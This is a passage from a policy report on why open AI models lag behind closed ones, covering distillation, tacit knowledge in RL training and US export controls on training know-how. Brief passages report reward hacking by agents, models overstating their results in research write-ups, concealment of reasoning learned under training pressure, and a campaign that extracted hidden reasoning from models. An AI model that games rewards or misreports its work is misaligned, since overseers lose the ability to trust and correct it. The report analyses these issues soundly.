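Data may also explain the gap. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.AI applied its previous model's recipe to a larger and more varied set of environments, which fits DeepSeek's view that tasks matter more than algorithms. Closed laboratories may have a data advantage that has little to do with secrecy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that they could pull ahead by running RL directly on feedback from their users, which an open developer does not see when customers run the model on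 their own machines. Differences between fields also point to data. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general index at release, yet *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest closed models in cybersecurity. A shortage of chips would more likely have held it back in every field.

Talent is harder to separate from money, because the richer laboratories can hire better people and give them more chips to experiment with. Epoch AI puts pay for junior research scientists at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

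Distillation (training one model on another's outputs) shortens the delay before others catch up, so the observed delay understates any effect of secrecy. DeepSeek used only about four billion tokens to distil R1 into smaller models. On a mathematics competition where R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax alone could have collected around 100 billion tokens. Epoch judges that distillation can make up for having several times less compute, but probably not ten times less, and that a developer still needs its own environments and RL to train a broadly capable model.

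These explanations predict different things, so better data could separate them:

- **Secrecy:** others should catch up faster on methods that a closed laboratory has published than on comparable methods it has kept private.
- **Compute:** the gap should widen or narrow with the difference in spending on chips, whatever anyone publishes.
- **Data:** it should be widest where good tasks depend on private records or user feedback.
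- **Talent:** a developer should speed up after hiring experienced people, with its budget unchanged.
- **Distillation:** the gap should grow once closed laboratories protect their outputs better.

The last of these may soon be tested. In OpenAI's internal attacks on its own models, O'Shei reports, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. If open models fall further behind in 2027 while spending on chips stays in proportion, distillation was probably a large part of what had kept the gap smaller. On current evidence, secrecy about methods probably accounts for some, but not all, of the delay.

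### How secrets get out

Others can rediscover a method without a leak. Cloutier and colleagues recall that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on giving models more time to think, and that OpenAI's earlier papers and hiring had suggested the same approach. An announcement then helps others by proving that the idea works. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which more runners seriously attempted after someone had done it.

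Outsiders can quickly rediscover much of a withheld design without matching its results, as happened with AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew only the outline of the design built a rival, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. By Epoch AI's reading of the published charts, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2. The team also used perhaps half as much compute, so the withheld details may not explain the whole gap.

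Know-how spreads through gossip and when people change jobs. California, where most of the leading American laboratories are, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law protects documents better than what somebody remembers. In August 2025 xAI, the maker of the Grok models, sued a former engineer whom it accused of copying confidential files before a planned move to OpenAI, and a month later it sued OpenAI as well. Such cases depend on showing that somebody took or used specific secrets, so they are much harder to bring against an engineer who takes no files but has a good sense of which experiments are worth running, a form of tacit knowledge. Epoch AI adds that people and ideas also flow toward the richest laboratories, which read open developers' papers, so the laboratories that are behind are not the only ones to benefit.

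Theft of training secrets is harder to observe. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had taken thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while working with companies in China. The case shows that an insider can remove confidential documents, but these concerned infrastructure, not RL recipes. A recipe would be easier to take than a model, because a description of an algorithm and its settings fits in an email. The weights of a model as large as Kimi K3 fill about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each, and a company can watch for a transfer of that size.

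The last route is through the product itself. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) describes an operation, first seen in early July, that manipulated the company's models into reproducing their hidden reasoning, without breaking its encryption or getting into a database. This route mostly leaks trained behaviour. A competitor that collects reasoning traces can imitate how a model approaches a bug, but does not get the environment in which the model learned or the reward code that graded it. A laboratory that hides only its traces or only its training recipes therefore leaves the other exposed.

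### What the delay is worth

The safety argument for secrecy, as for withholding dangerous tasks, is that it gives defenders time to prepare. AISI describes the gap in cybersecurity as a window for defenders who have access to the best closed models. Anthropic tried to use such a window in April 2026 by giving Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, and that an open-weight model with strong abilities of the same kind had arrived about five months later. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI and has a commercial interest in presenting the episode this way.

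It is also mainly an example of restricting access to a model. Keeping the training method secret may have lengthened the five months, but nobody has measured by how much. Finding a flaw also doesn't protect users until they receive the fix. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

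*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that open models are progressing so fast that debating whether to restrict access is pointless. That goes too far if defenders make good use of the time before open models catch up. It is a stronger objection to secrecy as a permanent policy, because each delay is temporary and defenders have to prepare again for each new model.

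OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) presents protecting exact traces as a matter of cyber safety, since a student model can acquire hacking skills without the original's safeguards. The argument is plausible, and OpenAI's student experiment supports it. The policy also protects OpenAI's revenue, so its adoption is weak evidence of how large the company thinks the danger is.

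The main drawback of secrecy is that outsiders cannot check how a model learned its behavior. Reward code can teach a model to cheat, as it did with Amazon's and DeepSeek's agents, and those cases are known because the companies chose to describe them. A researcher with access only to the finished product has to guess whether a bad habit came from a faulty grader, the choice of tasks or something else. Regulators are in the same position unless a law entitles them to ask. Hiding a model's reasoning also makes daily supervision harder. O’Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an agent has stopped following instructions, sometimes before it does something destructive. OpenAI can answer that the same reasoning trace also helps a competitor copy the agent.

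Part of this conflict goes away if a laboratory can share its secrets with an examiner but not with competitors. An examiner could ask whether the graders rewarded attempts that merely looked successful, whether training included offensive hacking, or whether it penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning, which might teach it to conceal its intentions. The answers would reveal far less than a competitor needs to repeat the training. This arrangement is less helpful to a customer watching an agent at work, because the useful evidence is the trace itself, seen just before the agent acts.

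## Knowledge that published recipes leave out

A leaked or published recipe only helps people who can make it work. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the term tacit knowledge for skills that people cannot fully explain, such as riding a bicycle, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." Scholars of weapons programs use the term a little more broadly. Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie's definition, which appears in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, includes knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". The distinction between unwritten and unwritable knowledge matters for governance because the first kind may appear in a paper next month, while the second spreads only through people.

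An editorial in Nature describes a case somewhere in between. Western researchers who wanted to repeat a Russian group's results knew that they had to grease a thread in the apparatus. They tried various lubricants for years before realising that one of the Russians sometimes ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. A recipe could include this step in one sentence, but only if somebody noticed that it mattered.

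### Copying lasers and weapons from documents

The classic study concerns the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, which a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and at the North American laboratories that had helped them. As Collins (1974) reports in *The TEA Set*, nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and some had preprints and internal reports. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone from one. Four of the twelve links through which the technique spread involved people moving for a long period. But anyone who had already built the simpler version of the laser could build another in a few days.

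Some of the missing knowledge could be seen in a working laboratory but not in the documents. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gives the example of a laser's large, heavy capacitor. Someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally have put it on the bench, making the lead to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. A visitor to a successful laboratory would have seen the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

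The laboratories with working lasers did not fully understand them either. One passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed precise machining. A British laboratory could not manage this and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Another group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, but could not get it to run and gave up.

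Not all of this knowledge was tacit. Scientists admitted to Collins that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but did not volunteer what they weren't asked. Collins does not claim that learning from documents is impossible. A later article gave scale drawings and part numbers, but the laboratory that set out to follow it first telephoned its authors and then changed the electrode material.

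MacKenzie and Spinardi reached similar conclusions about nuclear weapons in a 1995 study that is also a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories and examined the history of several national programs. The physicists who planned the Los Alamos laboratory in 1942 thought designing the bomb would be simple once they had the material, and allowed for 18 scientists and their assistants. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000.

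The Soviet bomb program is the closest thing to a test of whether written instructions are enough. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch of the American bomb with measurements and a detailed description. MacKenzie and Spinardi note in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article on their research, that the Soviet copy still took four years, slightly longer than the original. Missing know-how may not account for all of that time, because producing plutonium in a country devastated by war was also an enormous job. The two researchers add that engineers can bring useful skills from civil nuclear power or conventional weapons, and say they cannot rule out a quicker route to a crude bomb.

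The evidence on biological weapons comes mainly from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists. In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she says that leading virologists recruited in the 1970s by Vector, a Soviet laboratory, needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with teachers from an established weapons laboratory. American scientists told her they needed about two decades, starting from nothing. Experience with anthrax was little help with plague. These are recollections rather than measurements, and the Vector example is better evidence of how slow hands-on teaching is than of what people can learn from documents. Former weapons scientists tended to tell her at first that terrorists could easily make a weapon, then changed their minds as they went through the steps.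 If experts overlook so much of what they know, they will probably leave it out of their papers too.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues in *Barriers to bioweapons* that the problem is worst in secret programs, because they restrict what colleagues can tell one another. She opposes restrictions on scientific publication, which fits her view that papers convey little of what a weapons program needs.

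### What experience adds to a training run

A paper on agentic RL can list its algorithm, settings and tasks and still leave a newcomer unable to tell whether a run is going well. In *DAPO* (2025), a paper on RL for mathematical reasoning, Yu, Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong report that small differences in data or settings can grow over a run into large differences in the result. They also report that changes that should help often do not. They therefore watch the length of the model's answers, its reward and how varied its choices are. Reward alone is a poor guide, because the final reward on training problems often correlated little with accuracy on new ones. Someone who has watched many runs fail can recognize a bad one early and stop it. Published charts are less useful for learning this, because they mostly show runs that worked.

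Another source of trouble is that most systems use one program, the inference engine, to generate rollouts quickly and a different one, the training engine, to calculate the changes to the weights. Both have the same weights but round numbers differently, so they give slightly different probabilities for the same token. For a rollout of *T* tokens, the overall disagreement is

ρ = (p₁ / q₁) × (p₂ / q₂) × … × (p_T / q_T)

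where p is the probability that the training engine gives each token and q the probability that the inference engine gave it. If every ratio were 1.0001, ρ would be about 2.7 after 10,000 tokens. If every ratio were 1.001, it would be about 22,000. Real errors go in both directions and partly cancel, but long agentic rollouts give them more room to build up, and the learning algorithm may then reinforce the wrong things.

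The mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, because a rounding difference can change the path. DeepSeek's remedy is to record the path during generation and use the same one in training. It had done this since the version of V3 it released in March 2025, but anyone relying on its papers alone could not have learned of the method until more than eight months later, when its December paper on DeepSeek-V3.2 described it and called it crucial for stability.

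Task difficulty also needs constant attention, because a task that teaches the model something now may be too easy a few days later. Engineers have to decide how often to remeasure pass rates, and whether a task that the model never solves is too hard or broken.

Broken environments are easy to overlook when thousands of sandboxes run at once. Suppose that 2% of attempts fail because a sandbox loses its network connection, and that the reward code scores each of them zero. With eight attempts per task, the chance that a group contains at least one such failure is

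1 − 0.98^8 ≈ 0.15

About 15% of the groups contain an attempt that failed for reasons unrelated to the model's work. The run continues, and the average score looks only slightly low. Reward hacking raises the score instead. To catch either problem, somebody has to read trajectories and know what looks suspicious. Once a team has learned this skill, some of it is easy to turn into rules, such as Amazon's check that an empty patch fails every task.

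### Repeating DeepSeek's result

*DAPO* is also the best-documented attempt to repeat a published RL result. DeepSeek had reported a score of 47 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after applying its method to the base model Qwen2.5-32B. Yu and colleagues started from the same model with a plain version of GRPO, DeepSeek's published algorithm, and reached only 30. They then made five changes one after another:

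| Training method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| + let unlikely tokens become more likely faster | 38 |
| + penalise overlong answers gradually | 41 |
| + give every token equal weight | 42 |
| + replace problems on which all attempts succeed or all fail | 50 |
| DeepSeek's reported result | 47 |

The changes look minor. GRPO normally stops rewarding increases in a token's probability beyond 20% in one round of updates. A token at 0.9 can therefore rise to near certainty, but one at 0.01 can only reach 0.012. The model's attempts soon became almost identical, so it stopped discovering new approaches. Raising the upper limit to 28% helped keep them varied. Plain GRPO also gives every answer the same total weight, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts for a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. Replacing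 problems that were too easy or too hard brought the largest gain, eight points, although the size of each gain might depend on the order in which the team made the changes.

Even the reward code needed some ingenuity. Mathematical answers come in many forms, and a program that fails to recognize a correct one gives the wrong reward. The team used a language model to rewrite problems so that every answer was a whole number. For example, if the original answer is 11 − 2√6, the new problem gives the form *k* − *m*√*n* and asks for *k* + *m* + *n*, which is 19.

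With all the changes, the model slightly beat DeepSeek's score in half as many training steps. The initial 17-point shortfall is good evidence that a published algorithm can leave out a lot of what makes training work, and Yu and colleagues cite seven other papers whose authors had similar trouble. But the shortfall does not measure tacit knowledge alone. DeepSeek had not published its training problems, so the two teams used different data, and nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether it made the same changes. DeepSeek may also have left some details out on purpose.

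The barrier did not last long either. *DAPO* appeared 56 days after DeepSeek's paper on R1, along with the training code and 17,000 problems. Anyone could then run the corrected method without rediscovering it.

Agentic training has more parts that can fail, so a plain implementation could fall further short than it did in mathematics. The 2026 results are less informative on this point; the gain reported for Agent Lightning, for instance, comes from its own developers. A better test would be to give the same recipe to experienced and inexperienced teams and compare how long each took to make it work.

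### Code, colleagues and AI agents

Open frameworks record experience as code. Yu and colleagues built their system on verl, an open RL framework, and a user can copy their limit of 28% without understanding why 20% was too low. Frameworks also handle much of the work of starting sandboxes and passing weights between engines. But users still need judgement. A framework's default settings may suit the model its developers tested and fail on another, and somebody then has to work out why. Nuclear weapons designers, similarly, emphatically told MacKenzie and Spinardi in interviews that their computer programs, which have up to a million lines, had not replaced human judgement.

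Other people can also supply the missing experience. A hosted training service runs the engines for its customers, so they don't have to learn to keep them in agreement. Hiring one person who has done several large runs may save months, as it did for the laser builders, although American export controls can restrict what that person passes on.

AI coding agents could matter more than either, because anyone can use them. According to AISI's *Technical primer* of November 2026, agents at AI companies write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. In a report on Anthropic, discussed by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty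 range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing research. However, Anthropic's agents work alongside some of the most experienced people in the field, so we can't infer from this estimate how much agents would help a beginner.

Agents have done much worse at inventing training methods. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an Epoch AI experiment in which models tried to match a recent human invention that they had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The experiment compared the improvements:

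share of the human gain = agent's improvement ÷ human method's improvement

If the human method had raised a score by 20 points, for instance, an agent whose method raised it by three would get 15%. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15% and Claude Fable 5 reached 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method.

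This is weaker evidence about following a recipe than it may seem. Someone who downloads an open model and a published method needs an agent to install the software, find out why sandboxes are crashing and try sensible settings, not to invent anything. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) discusses a test that comes closer to separating the two abilities. Agents received the central research questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. So the agents could do much of the practical work, but could not be relied on to decide what to try or what the results meant.

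Ouagrham-Gormley objects to this kind of optimism about tools. In a podcast summarised by George Mason University (2024), she argues that new technologies, including AI, require new expertise to solve the problems they create. Epoch's experiment offers some support, because a beginner who cannot run a proper check might believe an agent's inflated report. In software repair, though, the beginner can run the model on a public benchmark and see whether it improved. Agents are also changing quickly, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. A result from October may therefore soon be a poor guide to what agents can do.

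### How far the weapons comparison goes

The comparison with weapons fits the largest training runs best. A developer training a model with trillions of parameters can afford few failed runs, and what worked on a small model may not work on a large one. Few people have worked on a run of that size, and a paper is a poor substitute for their experience.

The laser comparison works much less well for small models. The laser builders whose copy failed had no way to find the difference between their machine and the original. Software can be copied exactly, and a container also preserves the surrounding programs. Differences in hardware and network access can still cause failures, as Amazon found when correct patches failed their tests. But engineers can rerun the same files and look for the cause.

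Trial and error is also much cheaper in model training than in nuclear weapons design. Nuclear designers needed test explosions to check their judgement, and MacKenzie describes many of them as anxious about working without tests. A person training a small model could learn a good deal in a month from far fewer runs than the 122 Amazon made in two weeks, and could check the results against public benchmarks. People who train open models also don't have to work in secret, so they can ask strangers for help, as Soviet weapons scientists could not.

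Experience from ordinary work is also more useful for harmful purposes than it was in biology. The virologists at Vector had to learn new skills, but someone who has trained a model to repair software already knows most of what they need to train one to attack it, though they would still need suitable tasks and graders. Even someone very good at training models would still face the laboratory obstacles to making biological weapons.

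The biggest difference from nuclear weapons is that an agent's trained skill comes with its weights. The Soviet Union still had to learn to build its own bomb after receiving Fuchs's description, whereas anyone can download an open-weight agent another team has trained. The need for tacit knowledge therefore limits how many groups can produce new agents, but not how many people can use open-weight ones.

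## Export controls on training know-how

Under American law, explaining a training run to a foreign colleague can count as an export. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces, cover goods, software and information ("technology") with both civilian and military uses. Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the statutory definition of technology as information, "in tangible or intangible form", needed to develop, produce or use a product, software or other technology. A training recipe, reward code and an engineer's spoken advice could all qualify.

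As of December 2026, no entry on the American control list covers methods for training language models, so even most unpublished know-how can leave the country without a licence. Whether a licence is needed usually depends on who receives the know-how and what they want it for. The usual explanation of why open recipes are legal is that the EAR exclude published information and most academic research, but that exclusion matters only where a control would otherwise apply.

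### The control list

The first legal question is whether the information is technology for an item on the Commerce Control List, which gives each item an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Most technology entries concern another listed product, such as an advanced AI chip, and cover only information "required" for it, meaning information peculiarly responsible for the product's controlled performance. Training a coding agent may take such chips, but a recipe for training one does not explain how to design or make them.

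Commerce came closest to listing a training method in January 2020, when it controlled certain software for training neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images. The entry, 0D521, applied only to programs with a graphical interface for marking the objects. It belongs to the 0Y521 series, a temporary category for items Commerce wants to control before it settles on a permanent entry. Controls in this series lapse after a year unless Commerce renews them.

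Training tasks can contain listed technology even though the training method is unlisted. Entry 4E001.c covers technology for developing "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's protections to extract data or change how a program runs. The entry exempts vulnerability disclosure and incident response. Other entries cover technology for producing dangerous pathogens. A set of hacking tasks with working exploits could therefore need a licence, as could a grader built from an expert's protocol for growing a virus. Existing controls are most likely to apply to the tasks that a cautious developer would withhold.

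Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are labelled EAR99 and can go to most countries without a licence. Most unpublished American training know-how is in this category.

### Published information and research

The second question is whether the information is outside the EAR altogether. According to the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is "published" once the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further. Posting it on a public website is enough. The rule also lets an author send an unpublished manuscript, dataset or algorithm to foreign co-authors, reviewers or conference organisers, as long as the author intends to make it public if it is accepted.

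Two kinds of published material stay under export control: certain encryption software, and computer files that a machine tool or 3D printer can use directly to make a gun. These exceptions show that Commerce can keep controlling material after publication, but only if it names that material explicitly.

Section 734.8 covers unpublished research. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, the results are excluded from export controls if researchers in the field ordinarily publish such work and the team has accepted no proprietary or national-security restrictions on publishing its own. Applied research can qualify, and so can research that fails. The Bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs* explain that research intended for publication qualifies even if no journal accepts it. Berkeley Lab's *Fundamental Research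 Exclusion* warns its scientists that they also lose the exclusion if they accept limits on which nationalities may join the team.

Researchers who withhold part of their work can bring that part under export controls. Suppose a university group trains a hacking agent and publishes the algorithm but keeps the tasks private because they are dangerous. The tasks can become subject to the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) as soon as the group decides to withhold them. If they contain listed technology, showing them to a foreign student may then need a licence. A funder's ban on publishing the tasks would have the same effect until the ban ended. The rules are more lenient for researchers who voluntarily submit to a government review before publication, because their work counts as intended for publication once they release it in line with the review.

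### Who receives it and for what

If neither exclusion applies, the exporter has to check the destination, the recipient and the purpose. Nearly all exports to a few embargoed countries need a licence. The Entity List names organisations to which exporters need a licence to send specified items. For many Chinese companies and laboratories on the list, those items include everything subject to the EAR, even EAR99 items. Other rules require a licence when the exporter knows that the item will help make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles, or that it is for a military-intelligence organisation in one of several countries, including China and Russia.

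Section 744.6 restricts people rather than items. It forbids "US persons" from supporting these weapons and military-intelligence purposes without a licence. US persons include American citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, and anyone inside the United States. Support includes performing a service that the person knows may help. The section can apply even if the person uses only public information.

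### Four cases

If a company posts a paper on arXiv explaining its algorithm, settings and reward design, and puts the code in a public repository, both are published and therefore outside the EAR. A reader in Beijing or Tehran may use them. The exclusion does not cover unpublished details that the team later explains by email. Similarly, the regulations would treat the document and the telephone call differently in a case like that of the British laser builders. The call would still need no licence if it concerned unlisted technology and the caller was an ordinary university in an ordinary destination.

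**Explaining unpublished reward code to a foreign colleague in the United States can be a deemed export.** If an Indian citizen on a work visa studies the source code at an office in San Francisco, the release counts as an export to their most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, under the rule quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* A colleague with a green card is not a "foreign person", so sharing the code with them would not be a deemed export. The rule covers technology and source code but not object code, the version of a program that a computer runs and people generally cannot read.

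Exporting a grader that runs ordinary software tests almost never requires a licence, because the code is EAR99. If the grader encodes how to hide malicious software from a defender, the company has to consider 4E001.c. The exemption in 734.8 covers a university that intends to publish the code, but not a company that keeps it as a trade secret. Export violations can lead to criminal prosecution. In 2008 a jury convicted John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, partly for sharing data from an Air Force drone project with Chinese and Iranian graduate students. That case fell under the separate and stricter regulations on arms exports.

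An American firm sells a private repository of RL environments, with reward code and trajectories, and sends the files to a buyer abroad. According to Cyber Security News, the EAR distinguish between sending something out of the United States, moving it from one foreign country to another, and passing it to someone else within a foreign country. The firm has to classify the files separately, because one exploit among thousands of harmless coding tasks could be on the control list. If every file is EAR99, a sale to a German buyer ordinarily needs no licence.

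A sale to Z.AI, however, would need a licence. The bureau put the company, then called Zhipu AI, on the Entity List in January 2025, with a licence requirement for all items subject to the EAR. The same files would need no licence if the seller first posted them publicly. The control therefore restricts commercial sellers who want to keep the files exclusive, but not developers who are willing to give them away.

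**Paid advice to a foreign military laboratory.** An American engineer agrees to help a laboratory abroad train agents. The engineer needs a licence under 744.6, even for advice taken entirely from public papers, if the laboratory belongs to Chinese military intelligence or if the engineer knows that the agents will help design nuclear weapons. The case is harder if the laboratory belongs to the ordinary Chinese army and works on supply planning. If it is on the Entity List, sharing unpublished know-how with it requires a licence, but teaching only published information may not. In July 2024 the bureau proposed extending the limits on US persons to ordinary military organisations in some countries.

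The State Department's arms regulations may fill that gap. They control "defense services", which include helping foreigners develop or use weapons. Training an agent to control a missile would qualify, but training one to schedule uniform deliveries probably would not. The engineer would need to check these rules before helping any foreign country, even a friendly one such as Britain.

### ECCN 4E091 and the control on model weights

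The Biden administration tried to control AI models directly in its last week in office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created ECCN 4E091, which covers the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but exporters did not have to comply until May 15.

The bureau controlled weights rather than know-how because, it said, architectures and supporting code are often public, or easier to reverse-engineer than weights are to train. It reasoned that a rival who obtained everything except the weights would have nothing useful to run, and could not train new weights without thousands of advanced chips, so it controlled the chips as well.

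This argument works for a model trained from scratch, but less well for agentic RL on open models, which starts from finished weights and can need few chips. Developers may then lack know-how and tasks instead. The bureau itself gave a reason to take know-how seriously when it said that private algorithmic advances had let closed developers get more capability from the same compute.

Published weights were exempt at any size. The bureau judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks "for now", citing benefits to small research groups, translation companies and outside safety testers. It also noted that no known open-weight model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its other exemptions used a moving threshold, *N*, the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one using the most efficient published methods. A closed model trained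 with fewer than *N* operations was exempt, since there would be little reason to steal a model weaker than one available to download.

A closed model built on published weights was also exempt unless the additional training exceeded

max(2.5 × 10^25, 0.25 × N)

operations. If *N* were 2 × 10^26, for example, a company could take an open model, add up to 5 × 10^25 operations of private training and export the result without a licence under this entry. The introduction to the rule gives the fixed amount as 2 × 10^25, but the higher number is in the regulatory text, which is what binds exporters. Even that minimum was about six times Epoch AI's estimate for the whole training of DeepSeek-R1. Almost any company that turned an open model into an agent would have stayed below it.

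The rule treated distillation more strictly. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data that another model had generated, the developer had to add the operations used to generate the data to the model's total. If the generating model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train that model. A small model distilled from a large closed one could therefore have a total above 10^26 even if its own training used little compute. This was probably the closest the rule came to controlling a training method, although it still controlled only the resulting weights.

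For weights the entry did cover, the bureau would by default refuse licences for most of the world and approve them for 18 friendly destinations. It also claimed authority over weights trained abroad on chips made with American technology. Foreign engineers at companies headquartered in the United States or in one of the 18 destinations did not need deemed-export licences. The laboratories could therefore keep employing Chinese researchers, even though engineers who leave take what they remember with them.

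The Trump administration dropped the rule two days before the compliance date. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler told officials not to enforce it. The law firm O'Melveny recorded the bureau's reasons, including that the rule suppressed innovation and made diplomacy harder. The formal notice, which the firm noted was still to come, took 18 months.

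The bureau issued three documents when it dropped the rule, covering the smuggling of advanced chips, the use of China's own advanced chips, and the training of AI models. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*, the third warned that exporting chips can require a licence when the exporter knows that someone will use them to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It extended the warning to US persons who provide services for such training. The document created no new control on know-how, but it shows that Commerce regards helping to train a model as a kind of support.

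### The letter to Anthropic

Commerce showed in June 2026 that it could act without a listed control. On June 12 it sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular transaction. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

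Commerce relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, and on section 744.22, which concerns diversion to military intelligence. Mayer Brown says these grounds had never been used to restrict every foreign person. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the bureau said that using software over the internet was not an export if no software or technology was transferred. The Harvard Law Review adds that a user who sends a prompt never sees the model's weights or source code. Commerce could reply that a competitor can distil the model from its answers, but according to the journal, the EAR do not treat the mere possibility of extraction as a release. A customer sued on June 23 and Commerce withdrew the restrictions a week later, so the episode is poor evidence of what a court would allow.

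The legal objection would be much weaker if Commerce sent such a letter about a training recipe. A company that emails its RL code to an office abroad plainly transfers technology or software, and section 744.22 applies to any item subject to the EAR. If Commerce found an unacceptable risk that a closed laboratory's secrets would reach foreign military intelligence, it could therefore restrict them within a day, without adding anything to the control list. It could not use section 744.22 to restrict a published recipe.

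### The position in December 2026

A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 formally ended the regulations that had created 4E091. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that nobody had ever enforced them. The new rule covers chips, and exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes, even if the data centre is elsewhere. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need licences, though American-owned companies are excluded if they meet reporting requirements. The Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to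 American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding existing limits by renting computers in third countries.

This control can slow a Chinese developer who wants to run RL at the scale of Kimi K3, but it doesn't stop them from reading a training recipe. A training run on a few rented chips may not count as significant.

Some bills in Congress go further. Mayer Brown noted in June that the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce control remote use of listed items, was still pending. If it passes, it would settle part of the argument over the Anthropic letter, but it would not add training methods to the list. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would come closer to regulating know-how by banning the export of AI technology to China and stopping American companies from doing AI research with Chinese ones.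 Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

### Why the exclusions exist

The research exclusion goes back to a Cold War argument about Soviet use of American science. In 1982 the Defense Department pressed the organisers of an optics conference in San Diego to withdraw about 100 papers. That year, a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson concluded that open scientific communication had contributed little to Soviet military gains compared with other routes. The panel preferred strict protection for a few narrow areas.

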